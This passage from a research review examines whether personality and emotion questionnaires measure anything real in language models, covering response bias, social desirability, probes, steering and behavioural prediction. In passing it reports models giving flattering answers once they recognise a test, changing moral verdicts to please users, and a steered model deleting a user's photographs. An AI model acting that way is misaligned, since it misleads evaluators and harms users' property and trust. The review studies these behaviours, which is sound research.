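| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Estimated trait | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
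| Denies having any feelings | 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Wants to look good | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The respondent who denies having feelings is reacting to the content of the items, since both statements presuppose an inner life, but the equation still gives a strong bias. Some of the bias Meyer and colleagues measured could come from reactions like this, and they acknowledge that many items assume a body or a will. This can't explain all of it, because they found similar results in choices between lotteries, which don't mention feelings.

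They also found that some models are biased towards the top of the scale and others towards the bottom. A general tendency to agree with users would have pushed them all in the same direction. Each model's bias was fairly stable within one questionnaire but less stable across questionnaires and tasks. The stability within a questionnaire helps a model produce a similar profile when it is retested.

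### Larger and more capable models

Among the open models, the bias shrank only slightly as the number of parameters grew. Its correlations with the logarithm of parameter count were between −0.14 and −0.25 for the five traits, and none was statistically significant. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, and the difference was statistically significant for agreeableness and neuroticism.

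Whether the proprietary models are more biased than people depends on the benchmark. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. But one person's estimated bias includes noise, which makes people look more biased than they are. Meyer and colleagues therefore also compared the models with the average person, and the proprietary models were consistently more biased. This second benchmark understates people's bias, because opposite biases cancel when people's answers are averaged.

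The 81% to 90% figure mostly describes fairly small open models, whose median size was 7.5 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models had weaker positive correlations between their forward and reverse means, but ten models are too few for a precise estimate. The study predates the strongest models of late 2026.

### Reliable scores and profiles made to order

Bias can also inflate a questionnaire's reliability. Once the reverse-keyed items are flipped, two items with the same keying have a covariance of Var(T) + Var(B), where T is the trait and B is the bias, while two with opposite keying have a covariance of Var(T) − Var(B). If all the items are forward-keyed, bias raises their covariance just as a shared trait would. In a balanced scale, the bias terms roughly cancel across pairs, leaving only the covariance due to the trait.

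Meyer and colleagues tested this on 29 instruments: the five Big Five scales and 24 measures of risk-taking. Some of the risk measures were behavioural tasks, where keying refers to the position of the risky option. A respondent who likes risk picks the risky lottery whether it is labelled A or B, whereas one who prefers the letter B picks B either way.

Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated −0.95 with how well the items agreed in models, compared with −0.41 in people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' Cronbach's alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96, which most researchers would call good or excellent. On balanced instruments, agreement between items fell to about zero, and one task had an alpha of −0.52. The pattern held when the researchers changed the order of the answer options, kept earlier items in the conversation, or used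 probabilities instead of sampled answers.

Behavioural tasks are therefore not necessarily less prone to response bias than self-reports. The evidence from one of the lottery tasks is weaker, though, because the risky option's position depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses. A model that chose the safe option for gains and the risky one for losses, as people often do, could look as if it preferred one answer letter.

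Since the score depends on the keying, a tester can produce a profile by choosing the items. A model at the midpoint on every trait, with a bias of +1, would score 4 on extraversion if tested with forward items and 2 on neuroticism if tested with reverse items, the profile of someone outgoing and calm. If the keying were swapped, the model would score 2 on extraversion and 4 on neuroticism and look withdrawn and anxious.

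When Meyer and colleagues scored the forward and reverse items separately, every model's profile shifted more than that of the average person. On their common scale, the average bias was 0.09 for the average person, 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open ones. The bias was larger on the risk instruments than on the personality questionnaire, perhaps because the training data contain more material about personality tests. Averaging across people again cancels some of their bias, so individual people probably differ less from the models than the average person does.

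### Answering to look good

Balanced keying does not correct for social desirability bias. In the table above, the respondent who wants to look good disagrees with "I worry about things" and agrees with "I keep my cool", as a calm person would, so the whole effect is counted as trait in the equation. If the bias is equally strong in all models, their scores are too favourable but the differences between them don't change. If it is stronger in some models, the excess looks like a real difference in personality.

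Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found social desirability bias by varying how many items they gave a model at once. They divided a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches and started a new conversation for each batch. When the batch size rose from one item to twenty, GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 and its scores on the other four traits rose. The average shift was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, roughly enough to move an average person into the top eighth.

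They attribute the shift to the models recognising that they are taking a personality test. When shown five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Items in a batch can also influence each other's answers, which might produce a shift even if the models don't recognise the test. But when GPT-4 was given a single item and told it was taking a personality survey, its answers shifted about as much as when it saw five items together, which supports their explanation.

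A growing tendency to agree doesn't explain the shift either. When every item was reversed, the scores still moved in the desirable direction, though by only 0.54 standard deviations. More agreement would have lowered extraversion and the other desirable scores. In this study, the larger and newer models of the time shifted most toward socially desirable answers.

A forced-choice questionnaire is designed to reduce bias toward flattering answers by making the respondent choose between statements that are about equally flattering. For example, a pair might be "I am always prepared" and "I make friends easily". Wanting to look good gives the respondent little reason to prefer either statement, so the choice should depend more on which one fits.

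In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) built 30 such pairs, each combining statements about two different traits. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated each statement's desirability on a nine-point scale, and the researchers checked the ratings against human norms. The statements in a pair differed in desirability by at most 0.18 points. Respondents used a seven-point scale to indicate which statement was more accurate and by how much.

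Okada and colleagues scored these answers with a statistical model in which how well each statement fits a respondent depends on the respondent's trait levels. The answer reflects the difference in fit between the two statements, which allows comparisons between respondents. If testers simply counted choices, every point for one trait would come at the expense of another, and nobody could score high on everything.

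Nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families responded to the same 60 statements in matched pairs and as ordinary ratings. Each model played 50 characters with known Big Five profiles, once when told to answer honestly and once when told to make a really good impression. With ordinary ratings, the instruction to make a good impression shifted scores significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. With matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant.

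The matched pairs recovered the characters' assigned profiles somewhat less well than the ratings did, although most correlations with those profiles stayed at 0.50 or higher. This may be partly because the models gave 60 ratings but made only 30 comparisons. The experiment shows that matched pairs reduce the effect of a direct instruction to look good, but it doesn't show that a model without a persona prompt would describe its own tendencies accurately, because such a model has no assigned profile to check its answers against.

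Other researchers want to drop ratings altogether. *GenPT* adapts projective tests, in which the respondent interprets ambiguous images or completes sentences. It generates new material so that models can't have seen it in training. This avoids the numbered scale, but someone has to judge what the responses mean.

### When five traits don't separate

A questionnaire that measures five traits should produce five recognisable groups of items. In people, answers to "is talkative" correlate much more strongly with answers to other extraversion items than with answers about being organised. Researchers look for such groups with factor analysis, which finds a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that account for the correlations between items.

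In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as 100 different characters. For none of the models did the items form the five clean groups found in people's answers. The models scored between 0.24 and 0.58 on an index of how well a five-factor structure fits the answers, where 0.95 or more counts as acceptable.

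Even people reached only 0.71 on a similar questionnaire, so missing the threshold is not peculiar to language models. A clearer difference appeared when the analysis allowed for bias, using narrower subscales and an extra factor for the tendency to agree. The human answers then fitted acceptably or nearly so, but the same calculation failed to reach a solution for any of the language models. Cronbach's alpha did not reveal the problem, since it averaged 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.94 for Llama 2 when the characters' earlier answers stayed in the conversation. *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) reports that OpenAI models of the time also failed to reproduce the five factors under two styles of prompting.

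Sühr and colleagues had found a tendency to agree in the same three models when no character was involved. They subtracted the flipped average of the reverse items from the average of the forward items. This difference, which equals 2B in the equation, was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two, so B was 0.3 and 0.75 respectively. GPT-4's difference was larger than 89% of people's.

Results based on characters might only show how a model plays roles. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by treating 244 models from 49 families as the respondents. It first compared five Big Five questionnaires and found that adapted items could describe language models adequately, but the original human items did not. Even with the best questionnaire, four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92 between them.

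Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81% to 90% of such differences to bias. The two findings don't conflict, because the second is a percentage of the differences between models, not of the total variance. The two studies used different questionnaires, so multiplying the figures would not give a meaningful result.

Models that tend to describe themselves more favourably would score better on several traits at once, which could make those traits merge. Zierahn and colleagues found that training a raw text predictor to be an assistant moves its Big Five scores in the desirable direction. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove that desirability caused the traits to merge.

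Language models do produce separate factors on some questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* started from 240 statements about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers, with about half of them reverse-keyed. It found five factors, which it calls responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. They reappeared in a second set of runs and mostly remained when any one company's models were removed. None corresponded clearly to a Big Five trait. Models' self-descriptions can therefore have a repeatable structure that need not match the human one.

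### One dimension behind many questionnaires

If response tendencies drive the answers, questionnaires on different subjects should rank models similarly. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects ranging from empathy and self-esteem to conspiracy beliefs. A single component (a weighted combination of the questionnaire scores) accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models, and the next accounted for 12.0%.

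The researchers named the component the "Pinocchio dimension" because it seems to partly reflect how readily a model claims human experiences. Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated the items' content. Models high on the component tended to agree more with items about inner life and less with socially desirable ones, and each association remained after controlling for the other. When the prompt asked for the answers of a typical human, models differed less from one another on many items. A score based on the items where this happened most correlated 0.86 with the component.

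This gives some support to the suspicion that part of the apparent response bias comes from models accepting or denying feelings. But the students' six ratings, which included inner life and desirability, explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items related to the component. None of the six measured a preference for one end of the scale, so ordinary response bias may explain some of the rest.

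The 47.1% also depends on how Plisiecki and colleagues scored the questionnaires. They weighted the items according to the main pattern in the models' own answers instead of using the official keys. If a response tendency dominated the answers to a questionnaire, the score would mostly measure that tendency. The common component might be smaller with the official keys and balanced items.

Models from the same company could score far apart on the component. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, while GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest score of any model (the highest was 8.05). Anyone comparing the two on empathy or emotion regulation could easily mistake this one difference for several separate ones.

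### Differences that are not bias

These results don't show that models differ only in bias. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) looked for other differences using far more items than any questionnaire has. Wulff also co-authored the study of 56 models, so the two teams overlap.

Ten open models rated over 100,000 words on qualities such as how exciting, concrete or masculine they seemed, and produced 74.9 million ratings. Each model rated each word five times, which allowed the researchers to split a rating into separate parts:

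rating = overall average + word effect + model effect + model-by-word effect + noise.

The word effect is what the models' ratings have in common, such as rating "funeral" as negative. The model effect is a model's tendency to rate everything high or low, which corresponds to response bias. The model-by-word effect is how much one model repeatedly differs from the others in rating a particular word, after allowing for its general tendency.

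This last part averaged 16.9% of the variance, ranging from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it seems. In simulated data without any such effect, the same analysis found less than 0.04%. A model's peculiarities were also related across qualities. Its deviations on one quality were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other thirteen than from another model's, by a factor of 1.7 to 3.4 on average.

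Ten models can therefore differ in stable ways that neither noise nor a preference for high numbers explains. This is only indirect evidence about personality scores, because the word ratings can show that a model repeatedly rates "thunder" as unusually masculine, but they don't test whether such differences are consistent across the items of a personality scale. Kriegmair and Wulff consider standard personality questionnaires unsuitable for language models and leave open whether the differences they found predict anything a model does.

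## What questionnaires about a model's current state measure

A state score should change when the respondent's circumstances do. To test a state questionnaire on a language model, researchers usually take a baseline score, add a text that would upset or calm a person, and give the questionnaire again. The scores do change, often by a lot, but the reason is harder to establish. A model could give more anxious ratings simply because the prompt now contains an anxious story.

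### Baseline, text, retest

Huang, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Emotionally Numb or Empathetic?*, ran this kind of test on a large scale. They collected 428 situations that psychologists had found to arouse negative emotions such as anger, guilt and fear. Seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B, rated twenty feelings such as "upset" and "excited" on a five-point scale. The researchers then told each model to imagine being in one of the situations and rate the feelings again. They gave the same test to 1,266 people. The models generally reported more negative and fewer positive feelings after imagining a situation, although GPT-3.5 Turbo on average showed only the drop in positive ones.

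Asking a model to imagine being someone else makes the questionnaire partly a test of understanding, because the model can do well by working out how the person in the story would feel.

In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 about its "current state". Between November 2023 and March 2024, they gave it the twenty state items of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, on which scores run from 20 to 80. In people, 45 or more counts as high anxiety. GPT-4 averaged 30.8 at baseline. When a first-person account of a traumatic experience came before each item, the average rose to 67.8, ranging from 61.6 for a car accident to 77.2 for a military story. The paper reports that adding a relaxation exercise after the account brought the average down to 44.4, though the 25 individual scores it lists average 45.3. An exercise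 written by GPT-4 itself lowered the average most, to 35.6.

Response bias can't explain scores this high. Half of the state items, such as "I feel calm", are reverse-keyed, so a model that gave every item the top rating would score only 50. The emotional content of the text also affects the score, since neutral texts raised it less than the traumatic accounts did and lowered it less than the relaxation exercises did.

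The fall from 67.8 to 44.4 is the difference between GPT-4's ratings after a traumatic story and its ratings after the same story plus a relaxation exercise. Each item went into a separate prompt, preceded by the full text, so nothing carried over from one item to the next, and GPT-4 didn't become anxious and then calm down. Ben-Zion and colleagues say they use "state anxiety" as a metaphor for these scores.

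### The effect on a bias test

Some of the same researchers had already tested whether an anxious text also changes how a model does on another task. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) started with twelve models and kept the six whose answers stayed consistent when the items were reworded and the answer options reordered. These included GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude-1, all since superseded. The researchers had two OpenAI models describe something that made them anxious, or state a fact, and put these texts before each item of an anxiety questionnaire.

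All six models scored higher after the anxious texts than after the factual ones, and four of them also scored higher than with no text. The other two, GPT-3 and Falcon-40B-Instruct, already averaged more than 3.1 on the four-point scale without any text. All the items on this questionnaire describe symptoms of anxiety, so a tendency to agree could also produce such high averages.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then asked the models ambiguous questions after each text. In one, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book an Uber, and the model has to say who was not comfortable using the phone. The story doesn't include this detail, so the unbiased answer is that there isn't enough information. The models gave more biased answers after the anxious texts than after no text, but the factual texts had an effect of about the same size. Texts that produced higher anxiety scores on the questionnaire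 also tended to produce more biased answers, but this relation was weaker and did not hold for GPT-4 or Claude-1. GPT-4's training data had included the bias test.

This is fairly weak evidence that anxiety makes models prejudiced. The scoring counts naming either person as a biased answer, whether "the grandson" or "the grandfather", so the test measures how willing a model is to guess. A request for a fact may encourage definite answers, which would explain why the factual texts had an effect too. The anxiety items and the bias questions were also in separate prompts, so the text could have influenced the answers to each directly, without putting the model into any lasting condition.

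### Trait items move too

This study used the trait form of the State-Trait Inventory for Cognitive and Somatic Anxiety. Its answer options run from "almost never" to "almost always", and items such as "I feel agonized over my problems" describe the respondent in general. The scores rose after one short text, which shouldn't change how anxious someone generally is.

*PTCBENCH* found large shifts on a Big Five trait questionnaire. When the prompt told GPT-4o mini that it had recently been through a divorce, its neuroticism score rose by 11.6 points and its extraversion score fell by 10.3, on scales from 12 to 60. The prompts told the model to consider this context, so at least part of the change came from following instructions. The same event had less effect when the prompt also assigned the model a personality. Its neuroticism score then rose by up to 6.2 points if the assigned neuroticism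 was low and fell by 2.7 if it was high.

The paper also reports that models react far more strongly to such events than people do, but its figures for Claude Sonnet 4 are hard to reconcile. The text gives a rise of over 14 points in neuroticism after a divorce, while a table gives an average change of 0.07 for the same event.

Scores on trait items don't always change after a model is asked to imagine an event. Huang and colleagues also used eight less direct questionnaires and concluded that the models couldn't connect a situation with others that arouse the same emotion. They count this as a failure, but some of these questionnaires, such as one on proneness to guilt and shame, measure dispositions, which should stay the same after a single imagined event.

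In people, the trait half of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory has test-retest correlations of 0.69 to 0.89 over two months, according to figures cited in *Structural Brain Predictors of Visual Attention Gradient Modulated by Trait Anxiety* (2026). A shift in scores that is the same for everyone does not change such a correlation, so a high retest correlation across models would not prove that their answers to trait items are unaffected by context.

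Trait wording may be less effective at separating general tendencies from current state in a model than in a person. A person who has just had a fright can still remember many ordinary days. A model can draw only on its training and the prompt, and if the prompt contains a first-person account of an ambush, that account may be the most specific information it has about what the "I" in the questionnaire is generally like. The model could then give much the same answer to "I generally feel nervous" and "right now I feel nervous".

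To find out whether the state and trait forms measure different things in a model, a tester would have to give it both forms before and after the same text. Neither Ben-Zion and colleagues nor Coda-Forno and colleagues did this, and their questionnaires came from different inventories. A much larger shift on the state form would show that the model distinguishes "right now" from "generally". Equal shifts would mean that the two forms measure the same thing in that model.

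### Three explanations of a changed score

A state score that rises after an upsetting text has at least three possible explanations. The text may have changed some internal condition of the model, which the rating then reports. The model may be continuing the text in the same mood, much as it would continue a sad story sadly. Or the rating may depend mainly on what happens inside the model while it processes the question, and say little about its condition beforehand. The explanations make different predictions:

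| Explanation | If the text changes | If only the internal state changes |
|---|---|---|
| The score reports a state | It changes if the text affects the state | It changes, even if the state was altered only before the question |
| The score continues the mood of the text | It changes | It stays the same |
| The score is produced by the question | It may change | It changes only if the state is altered during the question or answer |

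The studies so far changed only the text, so their results fit all three explanations. Researchers need to measure or alter what happens inside the model to tell these explanations apart.

### Probes before and after the question

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) took measurements inside models before and after a state question. They used eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. Sixty of the topics were everyday, such as meal planning. The other forty, such as another rejected job application, were meant to bring out a particular state.

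As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A linear probe is a direction in these activations that goes with some concept. To build one for wellbeing, Martorell and Bianchi had a model answer about twenty neutral questions twice, once with a system prompt telling it to be sad and once with one telling it to be happy. The difference between the average activations, with each number scaled by its variance, gave the direction v. The probe score for any later activations h is

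s = h · v,

which is higher the further the activations lie towards the happy side. They built similar probes for interest, focus and impulsivity.

Two checks suggested that the probes pick up something relevant. In the first, the researchers added the direction to the activations in one reply and subtracted it in another. A separate model then identified the happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive reply in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and concept. In the second, models had higher wellbeing scores when told to reply "in the happiest way possible" than when told to reply in the saddest way. Such differences were significant in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and concept.

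After each turn, they asked the model to rate, for example, how happy it was "right now" from 0 to 9, and calculated the expected rating from the probabilities of the ten digits. They kept the question out of the conversation history so it couldn't affect later turns. They compared the rating with the average probe score over the reply before the question, and with the probe score just before the model answered.

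Over the ten turns, the average ratings for all four concepts rose, while the probe scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell. After adjustment for these trends, ratings had a significant positive link to probe scores taken before the question in 13 of the 32 combinations, where the probe scores explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in the ratings. For probe scores taken after the question, the link was positive and significant in 19 combinations, where the average was 13.6%. Because these two averages cover different combinations, the averages across all 32 are a fairer comparison. They were 1.0% before the question and 8.4% after it.

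The probe explained only 0.5% of the variance in the ratings when it was read at the start of the model's next ordinary reply, which is the same position but follows a normal user message. Reading the probe at a single point therefore does not by itself account for the stronger link.

Asking the model how happy it was also shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the start of the next ordinary reply. Asking how long its last reply was, in the same format, shifted them by the same amount and on average in the same direction. Much of the shift may therefore come from having to answer with a single digit, rather than from a change in how happy the model is.

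Most of the ranking of conversations by probe score was lost after the question. Probe scores at the start of two consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, while scores after the question had a correlation of only 0.12 with those at the start of the next ordinary reply. An equal shift in every conversation would have been fairly harmless, because it would have preserved the ranking.

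The ratings were not specific to the concept in the question either. A rating was more strongly linked to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and randomly reassigning the probes gave 8. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating differed by 0.77 standard deviations for each one-standard-deviation difference on the interest probe, compared with 0.10 for the wellbeing probe. Larger models' ratings were no more specific, and no more closely linked to the state before the question.

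### Changing the state without changing the text

Researchers can also change a model's state directly by adding a direction to its activations, a method called steering. When Martorell and Bianchi steered along a probe's direction during the conversation, the question and the answer, the rating moved as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations. The average change was 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the concept. In the two models where they also tried 20 random directions, only 4 of the 8 probe effects were larger than all the random ones.

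In Llama 3.2 3B, they also varied when the steering took place. The figures are changes in the rating between steering towards the low and high ends of the concept, in points on the scale from 0 to 9:

| Concept | Steering throughout | Only before the question | Only from the question on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
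| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

Steering before the question moved the probe scores for the previous reply by 9 to 16 times their usual standard deviation, yet only the focus rating changed noticeably. If the ratings reflected the model's state during the conversation, the other three ratings should have changed too. This is strong evidence against that explanation for this model, though the model is small. Asking the models how they had felt "while writing your last response" strengthened the link between the ratings and the earlier state only slightly, by at most 0.05 standard deviations of rating per standard deviation of probe score.

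Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested larger models and controlled more carefully for the text. While Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B worked on neutral tasks, Ferrara steered them along a "pain direction" that other researchers had derived from descriptions of pain. Ferrara then asked them whether anything had changed, and whether it was pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotional content, or nothing. Ferrara also asked the same question after an identical transcript without steering, so any difference between the answers had to come from the internal state.

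Steering barely changed the models' answers. In every steered condition, the two smaller models chose the same category with and without steering in at least 98.7% of pairs, and Qwen2.5 32B named pain in none of 2,880 steered trials. Yet a probe could distinguish pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy at the point where the models gave their reports. After a small amount of extra training, the models could also report the state correctly on tasks that weren't in that training. The information was available, but without the extra training, the models didn't use it in their answers.

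The steering also strongly affected behaviour. Qwen2.5 32B deleted a user's photographs instead of turning on a desk lamp in 80% to 83% of trials when steered with the pain direction, compared with 16% to 29% with a sadness direction. A state can therefore seriously affect what a model does without showing up in its self-report.

"Pain" may not be the right name for this state. When Llama completed the phrase "I feel" under steering, it wrote about guilt and worthlessness, never about physical pain. So the models might be partly correct when they decline to call the state pain. But a wrong label doesn't explain why they rarely reported any change at all.

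Ferrara also kept the steering on during the question and answer. At roughly the strength the original researchers used, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. At a much higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself, but also in 38.3% of judgements about a neutral passage written by someone else. The steering seems to have affected Llama's judgements in general, not just those about itself. This might also explain some of Martorell and Bianchi's results, since steering a model towards happiness could raise any happiness rating it gives. For sadness and fear, however, the models named the emotion more often for themselves than for the neutral passage in 6 of 20 comparisons, by 2 to 30 percentage points.

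The idea that models simply continue the mood of the text doesn't fit all of these results either. At the higher strength, unsteered models recognised pain in 15% to 79% of the steered answers when reading them as someone else's writing, but when asked about themselves after the same kind of text, they named pain in only 5 of 1,800 trials. The traumatic accounts that Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 had a much greater effect, perhaps because they were explicit first-person stories and the anxiety items had no option for "nothing has changed". How far a text's mood carries over into a self-report probably depends on the story and the answer format as well as the model.

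For the small open models in these studies, the evidence best fits the explanation that ratings depend mainly on how the model processes the question. A rating could still describe some condition of the model at the moment of answering, but it would provide little information about the preceding conversation.

### What the probes may miss

Martorell and Bianchi built their probes from replies in which models had been told to be sad, happy, bored and so on, so the probes may detect the mood a reply expresses instead of an underlying state. The researchers accept this, but argue that a self-report that doesn't even match the mood of the previous reply is a poor measure of that mood. That is fair, but a person who wrote a cheerful email while feeling miserable would give an honest rating that disagreed with the email.

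The probe score after the question comes from the same step of computation that produces the rating, so the probe may partly detect the number the model is about to give. Some of the 13.6% could therefore come from the probe detecting the rating itself.

A linear probe also measures only one direction. If a model represented its wellbeing across several directions, or nonlinearly, the probe could miss most of it, and steering along the probe's direction would leave most of it unchanged. It can also be unclear whose emotion a probe detects. Martorell and Bianchi cite earlier work in which emotion probes responded to the feelings of any character in a text.

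The models in these studies were also much smaller than the best models of late 2026. Martorell and Bianchi ran theirs in compressed form and did not let them reason before answering. Both papers cite work by Jack Lindsey in which more capable commercial models sometimes detected and named concepts that researchers had inserted into their activations. Anthropic compared numeric sentiment ratings with readings from emotion probes in its June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Martorell and Bianchi, Anthropic found at most moderate correlations and read the probes only after the question.

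## Whether trait scores predict behaviour in specific situations

Trait scores are meant to predict how a model usually behaves, and a questionnaire score can do this even if it reflects little of what has just happened in a conversation. Studies have reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether trait scores do predict behaviour. In the study with the most favourable results, the models played characters with assigned personalities. Studies of models without a persona have mostly found weak prediction or none.

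### Characters whose scores match their writing

The strongest evidence that trait scores predict behaviour comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023). The study gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the Big Five Inventory to 18 models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Google's PaLM. Each model answered under 1,250 prompts, which combined 50 short self-descriptions with different instructions and answer formats. In the larger models trained to follow instructions, scores were reliable and the two questionnaires agreed well. For GPT-4o and the largest PaLM model, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated 0.90 on average. For models without this training, the correlations were close to zero.

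The scores also correlated as expected with scores on eleven other questionnaires. For example, more agreeable profiles scored lower on aggression. Serapio-García and colleagues recognised that these correlations are weak evidence, because the same answering habits could affect all the questionnaires. They therefore compared the scores with text that the models wrote.

"Personality Traits in Large Language Models" tested whether questionnaire scores predict how a model writes when a prompt assigns it a personality. The prompts used a list of 104 pairs of adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", to set one trait at a time to one of nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high. Combining five traits, nine levels and 50 self-descriptions produced 2,250 prompts. For each prompt, a model answered the IPIP-NEO personality questionnaire and separately wrote up to 500 social media posts.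 A text-analysis service called Apply Magic Sauce then estimated the Big Five traits from the posts. Across four models, the questionnaire scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with these estimates, compared with the 0.38 the paper cites for people.

The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, published by St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García describes the method as a way to test how well an AI evaluation predicts real-world behaviour.

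However, the same persona prompt preceded both the questionnaire and the request for posts. A model told that it is extremely talkative can agree with "I am the life of the party" and write sociable posts because it is following the instruction in both cases. Suppose the assigned level correlates 0.90 with the questionnaire score and 0.75 with the estimate from the posts, and nothing else connects the two measures. The score and the estimate will then correlate 0.90 × 0.75, or about 0.68, even though no tendency of the model's own contributes.

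These are realistic values. In eleven of the twelve models tested, the assigned level had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80 with the questionnaire score. Its average rank correlation with the estimate from the posts was between 0.68 and 0.82, depending on the model. These averages cover only the prompts aimed at each trait, while the 0.67 covers all 2,250, so they can't show that the prompt explains all of the 0.67. A better test would compare prompts that assign the same level and check whether the characters with higher scores still write differently.

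The comparison with people is also unequal. The assigned trait levels were spread evenly from one extreme to the other, while most people are somewhere in the middle. A wider spread of trait levels raises a correlation even if the questionnaire is no more accurate.

If the character is the respondent, the result is still good evidence that its questionnaire scores and its writing style are related. A developer could use the questionnaire to check whether a persona prompt has worked. The result doesn't show that the score of a model without a persona predicts anything.

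### Twelve models without a persona

Han and colleagues tested this in twelve instruction-tuned models, from Qwen2.5 1.5B up to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B. The self-reports covered the Big Five and self-regulation, meaning control over one's own impulses and goals. Four tasks adapted from psychology gave five behavioural scores:

| Behavioural score | What the task measures |
|---|---|
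| Risk-taking | How many of 32 face-down cards the model turns over, when a bad card costs points and ends the game |
| Stereotyping | How strongly it pairs one social group with pleasant words and another with unpleasant ones |
| Overconfidence | How far its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy on factual questions |
| Inconsistency | How much its confidence changes when it sees its own answer again |
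| Sycophancy | How often it changes a moral verdict after the user gives the opposite one |

Han and colleagues used research on people to predict how each trait should relate to each task score. For example, they expected extraverts to take more risks and conscientious people to take fewer. About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the predicted direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

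Results for the larger models were somewhat better. Counting all associations, significant or not, 64% were in the expected direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B. Only the Qwen result was clearly above chance. One success among twelve models could be luck, but the next-best results Han and colleagues mention also come from large models, so the link between trait scores and behaviour may strengthen with model size. They did not test any models that reason before answering.

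The relation between trait scores and behaviour could even reverse between groups of models. Higher self-rated agreeableness went with more sycophancy among the six large models, as Han and colleagues expected from people, but with less among the six small ones. Both results were significant, so a rule learned from one group would have given wrong predictions for the other.

Han and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each model and task, so the 24% and 52% describe associations within a model and are less useful for choosing between models than they may seem. The runs of each model differed only in technical settings such as temperature. If a model's self-ratings barely change across such runs, there is little variation in them to correlate with its behaviour.

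They also tried to change the behaviour with a persona. This time they fitted regressions that used the scores to predict whether the persona was present. With an agreeable persona, the coefficient β was 3.95 for self-rated agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy, so a self-rating one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52, while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03. Across three versions of the persona, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, so at least one version may have had a small effect on sycophancy. A persona high in self-regulation likewise raised the matching self-rating without reliably changing how many cards the models turned over.

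The tasks are very different, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the one for social media posts. A post can vary widely in tone, which the adjectives describe and the text-analysis service detects. The sycophancy task allowed only a "yes" or "no" answer about a moral dilemma, and a persona can change a model's tone without changing its answer.

But personas can affect more than tone. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) built its prompts from the same 104 adjective pairs and used the IPIP-NEO to check that they shifted the intended traits. It reports in its title that the prompts also altered capabilities and safety. These changes don't show that the questionnaire score predicts which behaviour will change.

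### Comparing models, and correcting for unreliability

A researcher needs many models, and a behaviour on which they visibly differ, to test whether differences in the models' self-reports match differences in their behaviour. Juan Manuel Contreras provided both in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Its 300 items concern what language models do, so a failure to predict behaviour couldn't be blamed on questions about human life. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times.

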